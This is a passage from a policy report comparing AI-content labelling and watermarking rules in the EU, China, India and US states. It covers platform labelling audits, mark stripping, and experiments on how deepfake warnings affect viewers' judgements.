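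A real contradiction would need an American law that forbids labels, and Florida came close to having one. Its 2021 social media statute counted attaching an "addendum" to a user's post as censorship, and barred large platforms from censoring news organisations because of the content they published. A platform could have breached it by putting the AI notice that India requires on a Florida broadcaster's video. A federal judge blocked the statute the day before it was due to take effect. Even under that law, the platform could have shown the notice to viewers in India and left it off in Florida.

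### Copies without a visible label

Article 9 of China's Labelling Measures, which lets a user ask for a copy without the visible label, is compatible with Article 50 of the AI Act, although Article 50 has no such option. The copy still carries the mark in its metadata, and EU law does not require the generator's maker to add a visible label. A Paris agency that orders such a copy from a Chinese service must label it if it is a deepfake, as it would with a picture from any other generator.

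China accepts an unsigned line of metadata as a mark, but a service that sells to Europeans will need something stronger, which the Chinese rules do not prevent. The service can pass the Chinese duty to label to its customers through its user agreement, but it cannot do the same with the European marking duty.

China permits copies without a visible label and India forbids them, but a company can comply with both rules by not selling such copies in India. An Indian agency then receives a film with a label fixed in the picture, and if the same film is to run in Europe, the agency may have to add another label in a language and form that Europeans will understand.

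EU law is sometimes more lenient than Chinese law. The EU requires no mark on a draft that never leaves a closed production workflow, while China requires metadata in every file that a public generator produces. Marking every draft satisfies both rules.

### Art, size and wording

China has no counterpart to the EU's lighter rule for art, satire and fiction. In the EU, a film-maker who uses a digital replica of a dead actor can disclose it in the opening credits, but a Chinese generator would display a caption for the first two seconds. These duties diverge but don't contradict each other, because the EU rule allows a discreet notice without forbidding a prominent one.

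The difference is smaller in practice. The Chinese film-maker can ask the generator for a copy without a visible label, declare the use of AI when uploading, and let the platform place its notice next to the picture. In Europe, the notice can also appear in a description beside the video. Both routes keep the notice out of the frame, though a Chinese maker of AI micro-dramas must still put a prominent notice in every episode.

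The specifications for ordinary labels are mostly compatible as well. The EU's Code of Practice suggests the top right corner, which is also acceptable in China, and does not forbid characters of the Chinese minimum height. A label that stays on screen for the whole film satisfies China's two-second rule and reaches Europeans who start watching late.

Wording is harder to unify, because the Chinese label must be at least partly in Chinese and a French advertisement may need "IA". French law allows foreign words next to the French ones if the French is equally legible, so "IA / AI生成" would be lawful in both countries, though slightly confusing to readers in each.

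New York and California require viewers to be told that the performer is synthetic. The letters "AI" in a corner do not tell them this, since the same letters might appear on a video of a real actress in front of a generated kitchen. The American notice is therefore needed in addition to the European label, unless one sentence covers both. Audio works in a similar way, except that China accepts "AI" in Morse code. European listeners would not understand the code, so a radio advertisement with a cloned voice still needs a spoken notice in Europe.

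### Four qualities without a pass mark

A provider can satisfy every format requirement and still not know whether its mark works well enough to comply. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but sets no measurable level for any of the four. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) call this a structural gap in the law rather than a delay in writing standards. They examined software that produces synthetic training data and software that helps journalists check facts.

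They found that watermarks can spoil synthetic training data. If a watermark appears in thousands of synthetic pictures, a model trained on them may learn the watermark instead of the objects. They suggest offering two versions, a marked one for people and an unmarked one for training. In fact-checking, a text watermark does not survive when a journalist rewrites the AI's explanation before publication. No common metadata format can record which source each sentence came from, with what degree of confidence, and which words the journalist changed.

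Their analysis dates from March 2026, and later guidance has addressed part of it. They read Article 50(2) as requiring a mark that humans can perceive as well as one for software, which overstates the problem. The European Commission has since limited the marking duty to machine-readable marks. It has also excluded output that no human is meant to perceive, which should cover much synthetic training data, and has said that providers need not record a full history of the content. The objection that language models give different answers to the same question is also weaker, because the Commission defines reliability as how accurately the solution identifies marked content, not how consistently the model writes.

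The Commission has defined the four qualities in words but has still not set thresholds for them. Robustness, for example, means that detection still works after ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, but the definition does not specify how often it has to work. The Code of Practice uses two layers of marking to address this, and Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the reasoning behind them as a key development since the first draft. Two weak marks are usually better than one, but the number of marks does not measure how well they work.

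Text watermarks show why a threshold matters. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses a hidden rule to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before it writes each word, and slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but software that has the rule can count the green words. About half the words in an unmarked text should be green, so a large surplus suggests that the model wrote it.

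For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the software calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2),

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. In a text of 200 words with 130 green ones, *z* is about 4.2, and an unmarked text would reach that score less than once in 50,000 tries. Now suppose an editor replaces half of the words. The count falls to about 115 at best, *z* drops to 2.1, and about one unmarked text in fifty would score as high. A caption of 30 words with 20 green ones is no better, because one unmarked caption in twenty would match it.

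The company has to choose a cut-off. At *z* = 4 it wrongly flags almost no human authors but misses edited AI text. At *z* = 2 it catches the edited text but also flags about 2% of human authors, which is too many for a school or a newsroom. The higher cut-off favours reliability as the Commission defines it, and the lower one favours robustness. The law requires both but sets no level for either. The trade-off is smaller for longer texts, and the Code does not require a watermark in short ones. California's rules do not cover text, so the problem does not arise there.

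### The supplement film, place by place

The advertisement with the invented woman gives rise to twelve disclosure duties about AI by January 2027, assuming that the agency gave the generator its instructions through a chat:

- **The generator's maker** has five: the notice in the chat, marks and a detection tool under EU law, and marks and a tool under Californian law.
- **The Paris agency** has to label the woman as a deepfake for viewers in the EU.
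- **The brand**, as advertiser, needs a synthetic performer notice in New York and, from January, in California. It will normally leave the agency to insert both.
- **The global platform** must show Californians the provenance data that it finds, also from January.
- **The Chinese distributor** must declare the film as AI-generated when uploading it.
- **The Chinese app** must place a notice beside the film and write its own record into the file.

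The French television channel has no AI duty of its own, although it and the platform still owe Europeans the ordinary advertising notices.

The twelve duties can be met with fewer than twelve notices. Two of the marks can be combined, and so can the tools that read them. If the agency combines nothing and sends the same file everywhere, the picture contains both a European label and an American performer notice. Viewers in Los Angeles and Shanghai get both. In Los Angeles, the platform adds its provenance information. In Shanghai, the app adds a notice that the film "may be" AI-generated, even though the two notices in the picture already make clear that it is.

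### One film for every market

Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026) predicted that international providers would converge on one marking system that satisfies both EU and California rules. That is plausible for marks, because viewers never see them and adding a few facts to them costs little. A design that follows the strictest rule on each point would look like this.

The generator embeds an invisible watermark and signs a C2PA record containing its maker's name, the system's name and version, the time, a random number and a statement that AI created the film. The record contains no account details or prompts. The standard allows prompts, but no law discussed here requires them, and C2PA warns that they may include personal data and advises companies to obtain the author's consent. California has the strictest rules on how much information to include, and the EU has the strictest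 on personal data. Using a random number makes it possible to follow both.

When the editor in Paris adds music and the price, the editing program writes a new signed record that names the original film as its source and describes the later changes as human edits. The program also writes a Chinese AIGC line, which has to go in before the final signature. China does not require the Californian maker to include this line, but with it the app in Shanghai could state that the film is AI-generated, instead of that it "may be".

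The agency places a label in the top right corner for all 30 seconds: "AI-generated. No human performer is depicted." The first sentence is for European viewers and the second is for Americans. In the French broadcast, the label is in French and begins with "IA". For China, the agency adds "AI生成" at the required height, even though the distributor's declaration would be enough. At that size, the English sentence about the performer would take up roughly three quarters of the width of a vertical phone video.

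### Where that design still fails

The notice is only true of this film. Suppose the agency makes another version with a real actress in a generated kitchen. The file needs a mark in California, and metadata and possibly a label in China. The EU would probably not require a deepfake label, because the kitchen does not mislead anyone about the product. If the agency keeps the strict notice to be safe, it falsely tells viewers that the actress does not exist. Shortening it to "AI-generated" is vague enough to be defensible, but many viewers would still conclude that the actress is synthetic. China forbids malicious fabrication of labels and improper labelling that harms other people's rights, and the actress might also object. Someone therefore has to look at each version and choose the wording, so a company cannot rely on one automatic label.

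Other companies can also undo the design, for instance by dropping the metadata when they re-encode the film. The watermark may survive, but only a platform with access to the right detector can read it. The film's C2PA signature may also fail after the Chinese app adds its details. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the Code of Practice provides limited comfort about maintaining transparency from end to end in a fragmented online environment.

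Each duty is easy to meet alone, but they contradict each other in effect when one short recording has to meet them all. In a six-second audio spot, the American notice can take up half the time. A spoken "AI-generated" and the Chinese rhythm together need a little more than two seconds, which leaves less than a second for the supplement. Merging the notices into one two-second sentence would still use a third of the spot. The agency would have to make separate regional versions.

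The law also gives the generator's maker no way to know in advance that it has done enough. Even if the maker provides two layers of marking, a public tool and every required fact, a European authority could still find the watermark insufficiently robust, because there is no numerical threshold for robustness.

A label may not make the woman's testimonial lawful either, under EU consumer law or China's Advertising Law. The Chinese law forbids endorsers to recommend health foods and requires advertisements for them to state prominently that the product cannot replace medicine. Whether a synthetic person counts as an endorser is open to argument, but a regulator is unlikely to let an invented customer recommend a product that a real customer may not. The agency could therefore have to withdraw the film even if it followed the strictest labelling rule in every country.

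## Is AI content labelled where the law expects it?

In the EU, the most thorough audit so far found labels on only about a third of deepfakes on the subjects that most concern regulators. China's regulators report hundreds of billions of labelled items, but not how much AI content goes unlabelled. There is less to measure in the United States, because California's duties for platforms do not begin until January 2027.

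### Deepfakes on four platforms

The European figure comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Maastricht and St. Gallen. At the end of August 2026, they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords, using fresh accounts with default settings, and collected 10,722 usable posts. Fifteen of the keywords, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", relate to subjects where the Digital Services Act expects very large platforms to look for risks to society. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", lead to posts that openly mention AI.

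Platform labels appeared on 34% of the posts from Instagram, 21% of those from TikTok, 12% from YouTube and 5% from X. These shares do not show how often a label is missing, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated. Three authors therefore examined a random subset of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and applied the European Commission's four conditions for a deepfake. They watched each post once at normal speed and judged it as someone with little digital experience would.

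They classed 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. Of the deepfakes, 43 were among the 400 posts found with risk-related keywords and 32 were among the 100 found with AI keywords. The material included fabricated war footage, invented scenes with politicians, and deepfake clips hidden inside longer compilations. The median deepfake had 160,000 views, among those with available view counts.

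Of the 43 deepfakes in the risk-related group, 14 (33%) carried the platform's AI label, including any that uploaders had switched on themselves. Labels were clearly more common on posts found with AI keywords, probably because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also more willing to declare AI to the platform. Viewers of those posts need a label least, since the caption already mentions AI.

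Some labels are also easy to miss. In the full collection, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which viewers have to open. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act refers to "prominent markings", and a label that takes one or two taps to reach is hardly prominent.

Notices inside the picture added little to platform labels and captions. Of 141 posts that the annotators attributed to generative AI or 3D rendering, 31 had a visible watermark or a written mention of AI in the picture, and most of these already had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. In 14 of the 31, the only notice in the picture was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which a viewer who does not know Google's chatbot would not recognise as a sign of AI.

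### How much weight the 33% can bear

Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test legal compliance, so the 33% is not a rate of lawbreaking. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may delete a deepfake or restrict who can see it instead of labelling it. Within two to four weeks, one of the 75 deepfakes had disappeared from Instagram and three from TikTok, and X had age-restricted four sexual ones. The AI Act's labelling duty covers neither hobbyists nor videos published before 2 August 2026. On Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, only about half the collected posts dated from July or later.

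The sample is also small. Of the 43 deepfakes, 14 were labelled, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 20% and 48%. The results for each platform come from even fewer posts, too few to rank the platforms.

Two trained researchers who assessed the same post using a detailed codebook initially agreed on whether it was a deepfake 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68, a respectable score for such a difficult judgement. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, but platforms have to make the same judgement about millions of posts a day and don't have time for that.

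The researchers' methods could have distorted the count in either direction. They counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs carried a platform's AI label. But they judged posts as an inexperienced viewer would, which made them quicker to call something a deepfake. If the makers of convincing fakes also take more care to remove marks, the true share with a label is lower than a third.

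Earlier audits found that platforms themselves added very few labels. In June 2025, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined top search results for ordinary hashtags for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). About half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram carried a disclosure, even when hashtags counted as disclosure, and uploaders had added most of those disclosures. For *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, AI Forensics followed 354 automated TikTok accounts whose posts had drawn 4.5 billion views. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of their content, and 55% of the AI content had no disclosure.

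By August 2026, uploaders added only 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok, and the platforms' software added the rest. On YouTube, labels were much more frequent on posts from July onwards. The new detection system YouTube introduced in May could explain the rise, but so could a growing volume of AI videos. The studies chose their posts too differently for their overall rates to show a trend, but the shift from uploaders to software is large enough to be real.

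### Uploading files that are certainly AI-generated

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested platform labelling with files they generated themselves, so they knew every file was synthetic. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so this produced 17 files, 15 of which carried a machine-readable mark. The researchers posted the files from empty accounts with standard settings and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos. Of the 59 uploads across all platforms, 36 (61%) were labelled.

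Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a similar test in October 2025. Five platforms correctly labelled only 169 of its 516 posts, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
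|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's improvement is probably smaller than it appears. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Meta's generator did not seem to attach C2PA records at the time. In September, Meta's generator supplied only one of the 17 files. Instagram very probably improved, since it labelled both files from each of Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the two tests cannot show by how much.

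Labelling rates varied widely by tool. The platforms labelled all seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini and six of seven from xAI's Grok, but only one of seven from Kling, a Chinese generator. OpenAI's image carried the widest range of marks in the test: metadata, a signed C2PA record, Google's SynthID watermark and a signal that OpenAI's own checking tool could read. TikTok labelled neither that image nor OpenAI's video, and YouTube did not label the video. Viewers can therefore receive no notice even when a provider applies more marks than most of its competitors.

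In March, YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. The September video came from OpenAI's developer playground, which may explain the difference. Indicator also found that labelling depended on the platform, how the file was made and the device used to upload it.

This is partly because platforms look for different signals. TikTok's published policy mentions its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, YouTube's also mentions an unspecified internal system, and X's names no method. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policies of 40 platforms and found nine that described checking for marks embedded at generation. Pinterest also runs classifiers, which judge from the image itself whether AI made it. Instagram and YouTube must sometimes do something similar, because each labelled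 a file from the generator Luma that had a visible mark but no machine-readable one.

The platforms' disclosure rules also differ. X does not require uploaders to declare AI content, and Instagram requires it for realistic video and sound but not for images. An agency that posts a still from the supplement film on all four platforms could follow X's and Instagram's rules without declaring the AI content, but the AI Act would still require a label for European viewers.

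### How platforms strip marks

After recording the labels, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts wherever the platform allowed it and searched the files for marks again. Most of the original marks were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect survived.

Platforms have long removed metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, because a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives. They can therefore remove AI marks without intending to hide the use of AI. This still seriously weakens the EU's scheme, because the largest distributors remove many of the providers' marks when content is uploaded.

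If a viewer saves the supplement film from one platform and posts it on another, the copy may not keep the first platform's label either. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. YouTube did so for some videos. TikTok's ability to do this weakens any argument that it is technically infeasible for other platforms.

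Someone can also alter a file that has lost its provenance record and sign it again with a false one, according to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends the latest versions of the C2PA standard as a partial remedy. Even a valid record does not prove that what a video shows is true.

California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data, which applies from January 2027, has no equivalent in the EU. But a platform that changes its upload system for California may well change it everywhere, which would also benefit European users.

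### Generators that add no mark

Some AI-generated files are never marked. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the AI Act's duties applied. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the tool refused. They searched the pictures for metadata, C2PA records and known watermarks, and read each provider's documentation and any available code.

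Nineteen generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark to at least some of their pictures, and nine (18%) could add a visible one. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026), the published article, gives 18% for visible labels, as does the results section of an early version, but that version's abstract gives 8%.

| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
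|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App built on another company's named model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open model offered on the sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App under its own brand that does not name the model | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Marks were common among companies that controlled the whole system and rare further down the supply chain. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs built a watermark into some of their models, but many apps that used those models produced pictures without it. In six cases the researchers found a watermark that the app's maker had not disclosed, and some makers may not have known about it. California's new procedure for licensees is aimed at the loss of marks down the supply chain.

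The count of visible labels overstates their strength. All nine generators applied them to every picture, so no company was trying to identify deepfakes specifically. Five let users remove the label, either by ticking a box or by paying. When users can pay to remove a label, it mainly stays on pictures made by people who have little money or little reason to hide that they used AI.

These figures date from early 2025 and don't show current compliance. In the September 2026 upload test, 15 of 17 files had a mark, but the ten tools tested were well known, and most belonged to companies like those in the table's first row. It is unclear whether the small apps have caught up. Only three of the 40 apps and websites in the study, excluding Hugging Face, had a provider based in the EU, which makes the others harder for European authorities to reach.

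Every audit described here took place before the AI Act's grace period for older generators ended on 2 December. A repeat of the 50-generator study in early 2027 would be the first real test of Article 50(2).

### Why the EU's public database cannot settle the question

When platforms in the EU restrict a user's content, they must explain why to the user and send a copy of the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. Sekwenz filtered the database for the content type "Synthetic Media" and found 153,138,573 statements from September 2023 to 28 April 2026. About 129.79 million were for removals, 19.08 million were for demotions (showing the content to fewer people), and only 1.42 million were for labels.

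Taken at face value, platforms remove about 91 synthetic items for every one that they label. Several features of the data rule out that reading:

- **Most labels probably never enter the database.** The duty to explain probably doesn't cover labels that leave a post's reach unchanged.
- **The category describes the content, not the reason for the decision.** A platform may have removed an AI-generated picture because it was spam or pornography.
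- **Few platforms use the category.** Facebook and Instagram account for almost 98% of the explanations. Of the four platforms in the Maastricht and St. Gallen audit, only Instagram and X seem to use the category, so TikTok's and YouTube's decisions are missing.
- **The unit is an explanation, not a post.** One item can generate several.

Reported numbers can be misleading, as in Instagram's case. Instagram reported removing or demoting 99.97% of the content it tagged as synthetic from January 2025 to September 2026, which would leave almost none to label. Yet in August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI labels on more than a third of the Instagram posts in their collection, the highest share of the four platforms.

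The database is more informative about who starts these decisions. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of the cases Sekwenz counted, and very few decisions followed notices from users or specialist organisations. The flagging tool that Article 35 mentions alongside labels therefore plays little visible part in moderating synthetic media, at least on Facebook and Instagram. To find out how often platforms label AI content, the Commission would have to ask them how many AI posts they detect and how many they label.

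### What China reports

China's labelling rules are more than a year old, and its regulators publish more figures than any others. On the rules' first anniversary, the Beijing regulator announced that 68 large technology companies in the city used both visible labels and marks, and had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million during distribution (MLex, *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels*, 2026).

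The totals are plausible, because a chatbot used by tens of millions of people quickly generates billions of answers. But the regulator did not report how many items should have been labelled, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from these totals. The gap between 597 billion and 800 million doesn't measure failure to comply either, since most chatbot answers never reach a public platform.

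The companies did change their products. In the first week of September 2025, Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Three files in the September 2026 upload test, made with the generators Kling and HappyHorse, provide a small independent check. All three carried the Chinese AIGC field with the value that means "generated by AI".

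Enforcement has come in campaigns:

- In November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued warnings and correction orders and had apps removed from app stores for breaching the Labelling Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.
- In February 2026, it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, as TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) records.
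- In April, it acted against ByteDance's apps Jianying and Maoxiang and its generator Dreamina. Officials summoned the companies' representatives and penalised those responsible, but Reuters notes that they gave no details of the penalties.
- In July, it reported that short-video platforms had taken action over missing or wrong labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures*.

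The February campaign covered fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures as well as missing labels, so the number of people penalised only for a missing label is unknown. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the largest figure, 5.61 million removed items, along with more than 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. These figures are even less specific to labelling because that campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, all of which would be unlawful whether labelled or not.

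Officials also enforce the Measures differently from place to place, so a company's experience of them can depend on where it is based. Beijing's regulators told platforms to upgrade their review systems, while Shanghai's pushed companies to audit themselves and published material for the public.

### What outsiders find on Chinese platforms

Independent evidence from China is limited and mostly anecdotal. In early June 2026, the OCPL study still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote (the English name of Xiaohongshu) and in WeChat's video channels. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Rednote in February. Neither check used a sample or counted labelled videos. They show that unlabelled AI videos were easy to find after months of enforcement, but not what share of AI videos lacked labels.

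OCPL compares one campaign's 960,000 removals with the more than 130 million videos that people upload to the Chinese internet each day. But that campaign ran from April to June 2025, before the Labelling Measures took effect, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The February 2026 campaign is a better comparison and shows a wider gap, since its 543,000 removals equal less than half a percent of one day's video uploads. Most of those uploads are not AI-generated, so the comparison shows the size of the task but doesn't measure the regulator's success rate.

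Some platforms go further than the state requires. Rednote reported more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-made fake posts. Rednote has a commercial motive to act, because automated accounts drive away users who come to talk to other people. OCPL suggests that platforms whose income depends on traffic volume may have the opposite motive and tolerate more synthetic content.

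Labelling also differs between providers, and even between services from the same company. ByteDance's Dreamina sells label-free output to subscribers, while its Dramart service offers it with an explanation of the legal requirements. Users can also remove labels with free software from the code-sharing site GitHub or buy a removal service on the shopping site Taobao. The Measures forbid such tools, but some AI companies offer "watermark removal" functions that also erase the companies' own visible labels.

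Chinese platforms also label some human work as AI-generated. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain that this happens to their texts, and illustrators have begun to livestream themselves drawing to prove that they did the work. Errors in detection software explain part of this. OCPL reports that commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully synthetic images but only 55% of images in which AI had edited just one part, and that accuracy can fall by up to 40 percentage points on images from an unfamiliar model. Regulators also punish platforms for missing labels, so platforms have good reason to set their software to flag too much.

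A wrong label is hard to remove outside China too. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues reviewed, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal an AI label on their human-made work. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove a label that its internal system added, unless the label was based on a more reliable signal such as a C2PA record.

### The missing comparison between jurisdictions

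No published study appears to test the same platform or generator in several jurisdictions at once, so it is impossible to say with confidence whether local law or a company's general policy determines whether people see a label.

Indicator's author works at an American university and the Maastricht and St. Gallen team in Europe, but their tests can't be used to compare labelling in the two places because they were done six months apart with different files. A proper test would upload identical files on the same day from accounts in, say, Paris, Los Angeles and Delhi, and record what viewers in each place saw.

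ByteDance's labelling outside China seems to vary by product. The company labels the output that free users of Dreamina receive in China, whereas its overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no visible watermark by default, according to OCPL. But files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with CapCut, ByteDance's international video editor, carried a visible watermark and a signed C2PA record, even though they came from related ByteDance models. The CapCut files suggest that ByteDance doesn't label only where the law requires it, but nobody has yet compared one of its products inside and outside China.

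Anthropic marks the output of Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 wherever the user is, although the United Nations University points out that the AI Act did not oblige it to do so outside the EU. When Anthropic announced this, it had not yet extended the marking to older models. A single worldwide system is probably cheaper for a text provider than sorting users by country, and readers never see the mark, so customers have little reason to object. Customers will, however, pay to remove visible labels.

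The Kling files show that platforms can fail to label content marked under a different legal system from the one they follow. The C2PA checking tool returned an error for all three files from Kling and HappyHorse. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled four of the 11 uploads of these files (36%), compared with 28 of the 38 uploads of files with a valid C2PA record (74%).

The numbers are small, and the AIGC field cannot be the whole explanation, because the platforms labelled HappyHorse's video in three of four cases but Kling's files in one of seven. TikTok, whose Chinese sister app Douyin must read the AIGC field by law, labelled both Chinese videos but missed Kling's image. Still, a Chinese provider that relies on the field alone cannot expect Western platforms to recognise its files, even though one extra line of code could let those platforms read it.

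## Do labels protect people, or do more labels become noise?

Platforms label only about a third of the deepfakes that most concern European regulators. Labeling the rest is worthwhile only if labels change what people believe or do. Experiments suggest that they do, but modestly, and that labels also change how people judge the surrounding content. Researchers know much less about what happens when people see several notices at once, or the same notice hundreds of times.

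Disclosure could protect people in four ways, and evidence that it works in one way doesn't show that it works in the others. It could correct a false belief, so that someone who sees a fake image of a burning embassy learns that there was no fire. It could reduce sharing, which matters even when the person sharing was never fooled. It could help platforms find AI content, and it could deter people from making deceptive content.

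Platforms benefit mainly from marks. Viewer fatigue cannot reduce this benefit, because it depends on platforms reading the marks rather than on viewers paying attention. Platforms read them only some of the time.

Deterrence is the least certain of the four. Someone who plans to deceive will not volunteer a label, and can remove most marks or use a generator that adds none. They have more to fear from being traced than from being labelled. A label may still influence people who are only tempted to deceive. If the supplement brand knew every viewer would see that its satisfied customer was synthetic, it might look for a real customer instead.

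### Harms that a label cannot remove

Some harms continue even if every viewer knows that the content is fake. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake is humiliated whether or not anyone believes it is real. In its Guidelines, the European Commission therefore treats legality as separate from labelling. Child abuse material, intimate images made without consent and misleading advertisements remain unlawful when labelled. When a user reports a labelled image as illegal, the platform should disregard the label and assess the image only under the law that governs such content.

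Labels also cannot protect people from private deception. A fraudster who phones a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice will not disclose that the voice is AI-generated, and there is no platform between them to add a label.

Damage to reputations is a less clear-cut case, because viewers may accept a correction and still think worse of the person. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which fact-checks failed to repair the standing of politicians shown in deepfakes, and media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. The clips' unusually extreme rhetoric and small visual flaws made them easier to recognise as fake. Subtler fakes might fool more people, but the experiment did not test them.

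### Warned viewers who still relied on the fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran the experiments closest to the EU's labelling rule for deepfakes, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The video appeared to have been filmed secretly. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing.

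Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". People who know that a confession is fake, and know nothing else about the man, should answer close to 0. A control group watched a genuine recording in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession. The second experiment, with 275 participants, produced these average ratings:

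| What participants read beforehand | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| A reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| A warning that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Nothing, with the confession drowned out | – | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about three fifths. That is a large effect for one sentence, but participants who saw the warning still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did. The pattern was the same in the first experiment, which had 175 participants. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched a vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat. Those who saw the deepfake with a warning rated her guilt at 1.04, compared with 2.00 among those who saw the genuine video without a warning.

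Many participants believed the warning but still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's account of what happened, and they fill it with the discredited information for lack of a better explanation.

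The setting may have exaggerated the effect. Carter is fictional, and participants may have treated the fake confession as a clue in a story that the researchers wanted them to solve. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), makes chance an unlikely explanation, although it also used an invented case. It included two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Warned participants thought the politician less guilty than unwarned ones did, but guiltier than people who had seen no video. The warning accounted for roughly 13% of the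 variation in guilt ratings in one experiment and 6% in the other.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to strengthen the warning with a voice-over that introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voice-over only halved the video's effect. The warning worked better when the voice-over instead presented her as a respected doctor. This suggests that warnings help most against fakes of people whom viewers trust, which are also the most dangerous fakes.

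These warnings were stronger than any label the EU requires. In the British follow-up, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds and stated that the content was probably false. An "AI" icon in the corner of a video does neither, so ordinary labels probably do less to correct people's beliefs than these warnings did.

### Small labels in a feed

Two experiments tested labels like those on social media. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. For each post, participants rated whether the event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

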